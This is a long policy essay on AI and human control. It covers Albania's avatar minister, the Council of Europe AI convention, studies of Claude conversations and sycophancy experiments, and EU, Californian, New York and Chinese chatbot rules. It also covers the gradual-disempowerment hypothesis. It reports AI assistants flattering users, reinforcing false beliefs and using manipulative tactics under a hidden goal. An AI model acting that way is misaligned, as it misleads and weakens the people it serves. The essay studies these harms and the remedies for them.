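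So far there is little sign that Diella decides anything. JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reported that the government used Diella's avatar to present a procurement reform in a November 2026 video. An undated announcement from the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. The actor Anila Bisha has sued the government over the use of her face and voice for the avatar, according to Tirana Times (2026). Automation also doesn't rule out corruption, since the people who configure the software can still be bribed, and Start Magazine's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* describes corruption investigations involving the system's creators.

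### The Council of Europe convention

In June 2026 Albania also signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024.

The convention requires governments to respect human dignity and individual autonomy when they use AI, but lets them choose how. They must also seek to prevent AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges, and must protect people's ability to form opinions freely and take part in public debate. The provisions on remedies are more concrete. For systems that can significantly affect human rights, people must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest a decision that the system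 made or substantially informed. This would help a claimant under a scheme like Robodebt even if an official had signed the letter.

Public authorities, and companies acting for them, have to follow these rules directly. For other private firms, the text published by the Council of Europe only requires a government to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and to declare how it will do so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records declarations that differ. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private firms, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", which leaves almost any approach open.

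By 23 October 2026, twenty countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Until then, nobody can rely on it. Once in force, it will work mainly through national law, and it exempts activities that protect national security.

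### When automation helps citizens

Citizens can also lose control when government offices are slow. Someone who waits four months for a decision on a housing benefit can't plan much, and an appeal that takes another year is little use to her. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, cited by the Manhattan Institute, estimate that the UK's central government handles about 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year that software could largely automate. Saving one minute on each would free about 1,200 person-years of work. An agency could spend that time on people with unusual cases, but it could equally cut staff.

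Automation can also get benefits to people who never apply for them. In 2016, Portugal began matching tax, social security and energy records to grant its discounted electricity tariff automatically, and the number of households receiving it rose from roughly 150,000 to more than 700,000. These families didn't need to know that the discount existed or how to apply for it, which helped them more than a caseworker's discretion would have.

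Consistency is valuable for a similar reason, since a claimant's income shouldn't depend on which official opens her file. But a consistent rule works only as well as it fits people's circumstances. The all-or-nothing rule was consistent, but the parents needed someone with the power to make an exception.

These cases suggest treating favourable and unfavourable decisions differently. Software could grant a benefit when the records show that someone qualifies, while an official with real discretion would decide whether to refuse a claim or raise a debt. But a payment made too readily can turn into a debt later, which is how many Dutch parents got into trouble. The rule would therefore also need to make the agency bear the loss when its software overpays a claimant who gave accurate information.

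## Can law protect people from manipulation by and dependence on AI assistants?

Unlike a benefit claimant, someone misled by an AI assistant usually has no decision to appeal, because they formed the belief and acted on it themselves. Rules for assistants must address influence, which is harder to observe than a decision and harder to distinguish from ordinary advice.

### Measuring disempowerment in real conversations

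The largest attempt to measure this influence comes from Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Their definition of situational disempowerment covers beliefs, value judgments and actions, so they looked for distortion in each.

In reality distortion, the assistant encourages a false belief, for example by telling a user that a technical glitch proves someone is spying on him. In value judgment distortion, the user lets the assistant make moral judgments for her, such as whether her partner is a bad person. In action distortion, the user lets the assistant make choices that should express his own values. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next instruction.

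Language models read the conversations, which protected users' privacy. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Severe potential was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It came mostly from the assistant agreeing with what users already believed, and seldom from invented facts. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

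If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand means 100,000 of them, and the measured rate of 0.076% means 76,000. The number of people affected is smaller, because someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him may return several times a day.

These figures are for the potential for disempowerment, which isn't proof of harm. A doctor also has the potential to disempower a patient, since she controls his treatment and much of what he knows about his illness, yet most patients are better off for seeing her. Transcripts rarely show what users really value or what they did next, but some users reported confronting supposed conspirators, or wrote of a message they had sent that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They consider these estimates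 a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

The estimates could also be too high. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the model could still have mistaken moderate cases for severe ones. Because severe cases are rare, if the model wrongly marked even one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

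The problem may be growing. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, so personal conversations may make up more of the ratings.

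### Experiments on flattery, persuasion and dependence

Experiments can show how an assistant's behaviour affects people, which transcripts can't. Several in 2026 tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

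Next, 800 people talked to an assistant about a real quarrel of their own. The assistant either took their side or disapproved. Those whose assistant took their side felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. This comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery, since the other assistant was openly critical. No one can say who was right in those quarrels, either, and some participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

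A neutral assistant is a better comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues used one in a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Most participants discussed personal problems with an assistant in twelve sessions. People who used the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. The sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family, but didn't spend less time with other people.

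These effects are small, and the researchers had picked topics, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where uncritical support could do damage. But the experiment lasted only three weeks, and the assistant kept no record of earlier conversations. A product that stores what a user has said about their troubles might have a stronger effect.

AI models can try to persuade people without flattering them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a riskier investment fund. When they also told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained one, such as an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency. When they gave it only the goal, 8.8%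 did.

Yet the more manipulative version often changed no more minds than the other. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less persuasive. The model influenced people most on finance and least on health. On one health measure, a version given only the goal did worse than printed-style information cards. A regulator who counted manipulative phrases would therefore learn little about how many people a system had swayed.

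Evidence on dependence is harder to interpret. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the kind of chatbot use people were assigned made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent, but that may be because lonely people use chatbots more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming.

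According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), an AI companion can relieve loneliness for a while, but earlier research found that continued use could deepen the isolation that led people to it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes how this happens in conversations, as a user confides a problem, the chatbot comforts him, and he returns with the next one. One participant felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else".

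Both sets of findings could be right. An average over 183 people would hide serious harm to three of them, and people assigned a companion by a researcher may form weaker attachments than people who sought one out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the effects seem to depend on the user, the design and the pattern of use. A uniform rule is therefore hard to justify on the evidence about dependence alone.

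### What the EU's ban on manipulation requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative systems outright. Point (1)(a) has four elements, and a regulator has to establish all of them:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique materially distorts the behaviour of a person or group, whether as its objective or only as its effect.
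3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether to invest his €60,000 savings in his brother-in-law's restaurant. The assistant praises his courage and business instinct, doesn't mention how often new restaurants fail, and drafts an enthusiastic acceptance. The restaurant closes within a year. The company behind the assistant never meant to deceive him, but it had trained the model partly on ratings from users, who like praise.

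The technique is the hardest element to prove. Flattery isn't subliminal, because he could read every word of it, and it may not be deceptive if the assistant stated nothing false. In that case, the regulator would have to show that it was "purposefully manipulative". According to the Act's preamble, a company need not intend the harm, but this doesn't make every harmful pattern in a model's output a purposeful technique. The regulator would have a much better case if the company's own tests had shown that flattery brought users back, and managers had kept it for that reason. The regulator would need the company's internal records to find this out.

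The second element is easier to prove because an effect is enough, even if the company meant well. He moved his savings, which is a material change in behaviour.

The third element requires a comparison with what he would have done otherwise, and he may have wanted to invest all along. Figures from Cheng and colleagues show how difficult this comparison is. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical replies, but only 50% did after the sycophantic ones. So out of 100 people who were flattered, 50 didn't apologise. If flattery never prompts an apology, about 25 of those 50 wouldn't have apologised anyway. The chance that flattery made the difference for any one of the 50 is therefore about 50%, even though the average effect is large. That chance would probably be lower if the comparison were with a neutral assistant instead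 of a critical one.

A regulator can avoid this problem by relying on statistics, since the article also covers groups. But it has to show significant harm at that level, and a drop of 0.19 points in social satisfaction may not be enough, though the loss of €60,000 probably is. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They also treat the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, so on their view the assistant could harm a user who ignored its advice and kept his money. Under Article 5 he would have no case unless significant harm had been likely.

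Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must also distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm, but the provision does not require a manipulative technique or proof of an impaired decision. The preamble recognises that such harm can build up over time, and harm from dependence is more like this than like the loss from a single bad investment.

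An AI companion that tells thirteen-year-olds it will be hurt if they log off could well meet this test. It is less certain that the test covers a lonely man of forty, because the preamble's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of a minority. Sharma and colleagues used a broader idea of vulnerability that includes isolation, crises and major life changes, and found severe signs of it in about one conversation in 300. Even that definition may be too narrow, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy's effects weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI. A law that protects only vulnerable groups would therefore miss many of the people affected.

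The ban applies far more clearly to a system built to talk pensioners into buying worthless gift cards than to the flattering assistant. The EU's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models are broader in one respect, because they require developers to manage the risk of harmful manipulation.

### Companion chatbot rules in California, New York and China

Other lawmakers have avoided these questions of proof by setting rules that companies must follow whether or not anyone has been harmed. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and New York's law on AI companions are in force. China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025, and the adopted text may differ from the draft.

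| | California's SB 243 | New York's 2025 law | China's December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is AI | When a reasonable person could be misled, and always to known minors | To every user at the start, though no more than once a day | To every user, with extra reminders when someone shows signs of dependence |
| Breaks | A reminder every three hours, for known minors | None, but a notice every three hours that the companion isn't human | A reminder to pause after two hours |
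| Crisis response | A published protocol that refers users to crisis services | A protocol that refers users to crisis services | A human takes over when a user speaks of suicide, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Reminders, and limits on sexual content | No separate rules | A special mode, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Emotional dependence | No duty | No duty | Providers must assess it and intervene, and may not make it a design goal |
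| Status | In force since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | In force since November 2025 | Published for comment |

SB 243 covers any chatbot that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations, even if it isn't sold as a friend or partner. The law exempts some uses, such as customer service. Route Fifty's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* (2025) gives ChatGPT as an example of a covered chatbot. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

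The duties towards minors apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor. The enacted text doesn't require age verification, although SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it does. A company that never asks users their age will rarely know that one is a minor, so the law gives it a reason not to ask.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, companies must report annually how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information. If the number doubles, more users may be in distress, or the software may have become better at detecting distress. Companies don't have to report what happened to users after the referral.

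An earlier version of SB 243 would have done more to limit dependence. A California Legislature analysis describes limits on encouraging users to engage more and on giving them rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have required reminding all users every three hours that the chatbot wasn't human. Lawmakers removed the limits on engagement and kept the three-hour reminder only for minors.

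These differences matter to the two men who each talk to an AI companion for four hours a night, the contented widower and the man who has stopped answering his friends. In California, neither would get a reminder, because both are adults who know they are talking to an AI. In New York, both would be reminded of this twice an evening. Under the Chinese draft, both would get a suggestion to pause after two hours, and the provider would have to assess whether either had become dependent. Of these measures, only the assessment could distinguish between the two men, but it would reduce their privacy.

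### When users like what may harm them

Companies have little commercial reason to change an assistant that users enjoy. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random.

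Regulators who order companies to suppress these conversations therefore overrule the people they want to protect, but trusting users' ratings may allow companies to train models on approval that users would later withdraw.

Asking users to rate their conversations again after a month would help with AI-written messages they regret sending, but would do little about false beliefs. Users who had sent such a message and regretted it rated those conversations well below average. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs scored above average, presumably because the users didn't know the beliefs were false.

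People's stated preferences also depend on how the question is worded. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people preferred an assistant's original replies when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose a retrained model's replies more often, though not clearly more than half the time. Users seem to have more than one preference about these conversations, and a thumbs-up button records their immediate one.

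Training on approval doesn't necessarily make disempowering replies more common. Sharma and colleagues took a model that scores replies during training, which had been taught to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, and had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts. This made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. A company that wants fewer of them will probably have to train for that directly.

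### Labels, design rules, audits and bans

The simplest rule is to tell people they are talking to a machine. This prevents one kind of deception, but it doesn't seem to weaken the effect of flattery. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed a human wrote it, but the reply shifted their judgment just as much.

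More specific disclosure can work. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot tried to push people towards a negative belief, and some of them saw warnings that identified its manipulative tactics during the conversation. Their beliefs moved by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 for people without the warnings, a difference of about half a standard deviation. However, the researchers had given that chatbot an objective, and an assistant that merely agrees too much has no such objective to expose. A company would also be unlikely to write sharp warnings about its own product, so independent software might have to provide them.

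Design duties suit dangers that everyone can recognise. A company can check that its chatbot gives suicidal users a crisis number and doesn't plead with users to stay when they try to leave. Break reminders are just as easy to check, but they address only the length of a conversation, and a chatbot can do harm in five minutes, for example by telling a user that his sister is a narcissist.

Limits on optimising for engagement address the cause more directly, but they are difficult to write. A ban on encouraging more use would cover a language tutor that urges its students to practise every day. It might not cover a companion trained only on satisfaction ratings, even though flattery raises those too. A narrower rule could forbid unpredictable rewards and appeals to guilt when a user tries to leave. For other practices, the law could require companies to show that they had tested whether changes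 meant to increase use also increased dependence.

Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require independent audits of a model's behaviour before release. An auditor could give the model 2,000 disputes in which people had judged the user to be in the wrong, and count how often it took the user's side. The test would need as many disputes in which the user was right, because otherwise a model that always sided against the user would pass. It would also need to cover several subjects and countries, because in Akbulut and colleagues' studies, results in one field didn't predict those in another, and participants in India often responded differently from those in Britain and the United States.

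Tests before release can't show how people use a product over months. That requires analysing real conversations, as Anthropic did with its own. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could run the same analysis. A law could require large providers to do so and to let an outside auditor check the results. At present, a company that measures and publishes its rate of troubling conversations looks worse than one that never counts them. Placing the same duty on all large providers would remove that disadvantage.

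The case for bans is strongest for children. A rival Californian bill, AB 1064, would have restricted minors' access to companion chatbots more tightly, and Route Fifty reported that child advocates thought it protected children better. Governor Newsom didn't sign it. ArcaMax quoted an industry association's warning that the bill would discourage companies from offering minors any chatbot at all. The warning has some merit if the definition of a companion is broad enough to include ChatGPT, because a fifteen-year-old could lose help with algebra as well as romantic role-play. Banning only particular features, such as romantic role-play with minors, would avoid most of that loss. For adults, the results of trials on dependence are too mixed to support a general ban.

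### Free speech and adult choice

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that SB 243's language was too broad and would invite lawsuits under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide that was then at an early stage. Even if the output itself is not protected, users have an interest in reading it without state interference.

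The objection is much stronger against a duty not to agree with users too much than against a duty to display a crisis number or let users leave, because only the first requires someone to decide which opinions deserve agreement. If a user tells his assistant that the local government is corrupt, a rule against "validating questionable beliefs" could make the company steer him away from a true accusation. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by having auditors publish how often a model sides with users who are in the wrong, and letting the company decide what to do about it.

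Some evidence also supports the argument from adult choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, whose most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the people who picked the sycophantic assistant had just tried the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues infer that offering users a choice of styles won't be enough to reduce sycophancy. Someone who values choice could reply that these adults wanted comfort, knew where to find it and were entitled to it.

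The reply works only if people knew what they were choosing. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. A person who wants a second opinion and gets his own back hasn't received what he asked for, though someone who just wants a sympathetic ear has no complaint. Consumer law has long dealt with products that aren't what they seem, and it could require a company that advertises impartial advice to show that its assistant provides it.

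The law could also help people keep to their own decisions by requiring companions to enforce limits that users set in advance, such as an hour a night. The limit would hold even if the user later asked for more time, and the user could lift it only after a day's delay. As in Andrea's arrangement with Bob over the keys to her alcohol cupboard, the person under the restriction chooses it. This wouldn't help a man who never sets a limit, but the widower could go on as before, and nobody would have to read either man's conversations.

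## Can regulation prevent a gradual loss of collective human influence?

People can limit their own use of chatbots, but they can't individually decide how much their employers, newspapers and governments rely on AI. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people will lose influence over institutions that no longer need them, even if every AI system does what its operator asks. Kulveit and colleagues, who developed the hypothesis, write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping this.

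### The argument

Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, though imperfectly and not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
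4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence over one system speeds up losses in the others.
6. So people could end up permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

Society's dependence on human work is easy to overlook because it has always existed. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by working, and companies decide what to produce based on what people buy. If AI does most of the work, the money will go to whoever owns or controls the AI, and companies will produce what those buyers want.

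People might still live well in such an economy while directing a shrinking share of it, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

Ideas have also depended on people. A cult that ruins its followers eventually runs short of them, which has limited how harmful a successful ideology can be. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and says the whole spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It treats social media as proof that algorithms can already shift elections. That is too confident, since experiments that changed Facebook users' feeds during the 2020 US election found little effect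 on their political attitudes.

States need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police, so they have to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. A police officer, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that no longer needs its citizens to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and can ignore them. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, uses the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens of those two countries are fairly well off but have little say in who governs them, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

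A healthy state may not be able to rescue a failing economy, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A rescue can also create a new dependence. If the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, nobody goes hungry, but citizens then depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes.

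### Objections and replies

AI might strengthen people's influence instead. An assistant that faithfully represented a citizen could read every bill, warn her about any clauses that affect her, and negotiate on her behalf. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list such delegates among their remedies. Delegates could help most where people don't organise because it takes too much time, as with small shareholders or tenants of the same landlord.

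But a negotiator also needs something to bargain with. Even a brilliant lawyer can't win much for a union if the employer could replace its members overnight. Companies and ministries would also have delegates, probably better ones. Delegates would therefore be most useful while people can still withhold their work and votes, and could use that time to secure rights that outlast this bargaining power.

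Retired people are probably the best evidence against the argument that people lose influence when their work is no longer needed, since ownership and votes don't depend on having a job. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies protect their pensions because they vote in large numbers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one even though oil gives the state revenue that depends little on most citizens' work.

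The reply is that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that Norway still needs its workforce, so neither case shows what happens when a state needs almost nobody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people could keep formal authority but lose effective influence, so they might go on voting for politicians who can't change what AI systems do. Property owners can lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Still, the examples of pensioners and Norway suggest that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, perhaps by generations.

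AI may eventually do nearly all the tasks that displaced workers could move to. Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, so the people they displaced found other work, and living standards rose. Rising wages wouldn't show that workers are safe from AI, because in one simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, wages grow at first and collapse shortly before full automation. Higher incomes also wouldn't guarantee influence, since a person can grow richer while losing it.

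Some critics doubt that people have much collective influence to lose, because institutions may already serve a minority. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied 1,779 policy questions and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites, the citizens generally lost. But losing what influence remains could still be very bad, and the finding supports the claim that economic power turns into political power.

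The hypothesis also assumes that AI will keep improving while the institutions around it decay. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this as a common assumption of gradual scenarios. The assumption might be wrong, because chip factories and power grids need functioning states and skilled people, at least until AI can replace them.

### What current evidence supports

Current evidence is mainly about whether AI can replace human work. AI agents now write software and complete some research tasks without help. Research is the sort of work people were expected to move into when machines took the simpler jobs, so this weakens the comparison with earlier automation. But a model that can do some of a researcher's tasks can't necessarily replace the researcher, who also decides which questions are worth asking and whether an answer is good enough.

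Many people use AI in their jobs without being replaced by it. An accountant who uses AI every day still draws a salary and can still resign in protest, so the number of people who use AI doesn't measure how much influence people have lost.

But people could lose influence before they lose their jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans in those teams defer to the assistant on value judgments, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from what people want while everyone is still employed.

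The claim that institutions will serve people less if they need people less has much weaker support. It rests on history and on comparisons such as the rentier state, and the examples of pensioners and Norway count somewhat against it. The argument probably depends on this claim more than any other. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, takes the problem seriously but says it is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are and which interventions would help. That seems about right, and this uncertainty favours measures that are cheap or useful for other reasons.

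### What it means for a group to be in control

By Chin and colleagues' definition, a person or group needs four things to be in control. It must be able to choose and change its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and its parts must work toward roughly the same ends.

Suppose a city council wants to lower rents. It must be free to choose that goal and able to track rents, pass a rule and enforce it. It also needs enough officials who understand housing and a planning office that isn't working towards the opposite goal. The council could lose control at any of these points without any AI system gaining it. For instance, it might adopt targets from a consultant's AI model that are based on the number of new flats because this is easy to measure, and stop checking whether anyone can afford them.

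Humanity has no governing council, but it can sometimes act as a group. For example, scientists noticed that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is slowly recovering.

On this account, a group that delegates a task keeps control as long as it can take the task back. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then got worse in unusual cases, and the company began hiring people again, which it could do because trained people were still available. A country that had stopped training judges or nurses for twenty years couldn't correct the mistake so quickly.

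Chin and colleagues propose giving AI systems responsibility step by step, as an employer promotes staff, and demoting them when they do worse than what they replaced. This suggests that the law should protect people's ability to take back responsibility they have given to AI, which is more manageable than preserving human influence in general.

### Indicators of human influence

Governments need to measure a gradual loss of human influence before they can respond to it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy alongside labour's, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Statistical offices already publish labour's share of national income, so some of this tracking would be cheap.

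California has made a small start. A law signed in September 2026 requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). The requirement will not cover companies that stop replacing people who leave, and an employer may be able to attribute a layoff to "restructuring" instead of AI.

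The larger difficulty is that formal human involvement is the easiest kind to count. If a person signs every decision at a bank, a survey could count all its decisions as made by people, even if that person never changes one. A more useful indicator would be how often human involvement changed the result, or how long the bank could operate if its AI supplier failed. A ministry could directly test whether it can operate a service without AI by running it that way for two days each year.

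Indicators don't restrain anyone by themselves, so a legislature could attach consequences to them in advance, such as an automatic review of tax law if labour's share of income fell from 60% to 50%. Agreeing on that threshold would be easier now than after the companies that benefit from the decline have become much richer.

### Taxes and shared ownership

A token tax would charge for each token, or small chunk of text, that a language model reads or writes. *Position* argues that governments should introduce such a tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Like a fuel duty, it would raise more money as use grows. It would also make human work slightly cheaper compared with AI.

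Tokens are a poor measure of value, however. At a tax rate of $1 per million tokens, the tax would be one cent for a model that solved a legal problem in 10,000 tokens and one dollar for a less efficient model that needed a million. A developer could also redesign its model to use longer tokens and pay less tax for the same text. A tax on the profits or sales of AI services would avoid these problems, though companies already shift profits between countries to reduce their taxes.

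If living off AI revenue makes governments lose interest in citizens, the tax could also add to the problem by making governments more dependent on that revenue. It therefore matters who controls the money. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and voters defend it fiercely, but legislators still decide its size. Shares that citizens held in their own names would be harder to take away.

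A citizens' fund could replace the wages that workers lose to AI. Suppose that in an economy of 100 units, workers earn 60 and own no capital. AI expands the economy to 150 but cuts workers' share to 20%, so they earn 30 and owners of capital get the other 120. A fund that owned a quarter of all capital would receive 30, enough to restore workers to their old income of 60.

People would still have a smaller share of the economy, 40% instead of 60%, and they couldn't gain leverage by withholding their dividends the way workers do by withholding labor. Wider ownership protects well against poverty, but it protects influence only if the shares carry votes and people have some way to use those votes together. Helping them do that is one of the more promising uses of AI delegates.

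### Roles reserved for people

Lawmakers can also reserve certain work for humans. Another of California's September laws bars lawyers from delegating core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. A weaker Tennessee law forbids companies to advertise an AI system as a qualified mental health professional and lets people sue over violations (LexBlog, 2026). It does not stop people from discussing their problems with a chatbot.

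Reserving a role for humans can deprive people of a service they could otherwise afford. If AI could draft a tenant's defence for a few dollars, a ban on using it would protect lawyers' income but might leave the tenant with no defence. The reserved role can also become a formality if the human approves everything the AI produces.

The case for reserving jobs for humans is strongest where a person's refusal acts as a check on power. Soldiers, police officers, judges and election officials can decline to carry out an unlawful order, and a ruler who needs thousands of them has to worry that they will. A government seldom needs the consent of copywriters or accountants to stay in power. A law that reserved for humans the power to arrest, detain, convict and count votes would protect more collective influence than one that covered ten times as many jobs. The law would also have to keep enough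 people in these roles, because one officer who commands 5,000 police drones is a much weaker check than 5,000 officers.

### Limits on legal personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. Companies are legal persons, and some writers worry that AI systems could become legal persons too and accumulate wealth. Several US states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood.

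The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that had introduced or passed laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho acted in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The article lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker, shows it became law in April 2026. Tennessee's definition of a "person" now excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine. The bill's sponsors pointed to AI chief executives and chatbots on ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

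Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026) lists no action after a referral on 1 April. A Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

These laws prevent an AI system from owning a bank account in its own name, but not from running a company. *Idaho Legislation* expressly leaves the status of existing corporations untouched, so a firm with one human director who signs whatever the software recommends can hold property, hire people and fund political campaigns. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by barring organisations from appointing AI to management or staff roles, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State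 Races Next Year* (2025). Even under that bill, a human director could keep the title and follow the software's recommendations.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite. AI agents would act through special corporations, called A-corps, with human owners, partly so that someone harmed by an agent could tell whom to hold liable. The paper considers the objection that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment, and replies that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case and that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political. This reply is fair but incomplete, because where the profits go affects whether a political remedy stays possible. An A-corp whose owners could in practice dismiss the agent and take the money would be much safer than one whose owners were passive investors.

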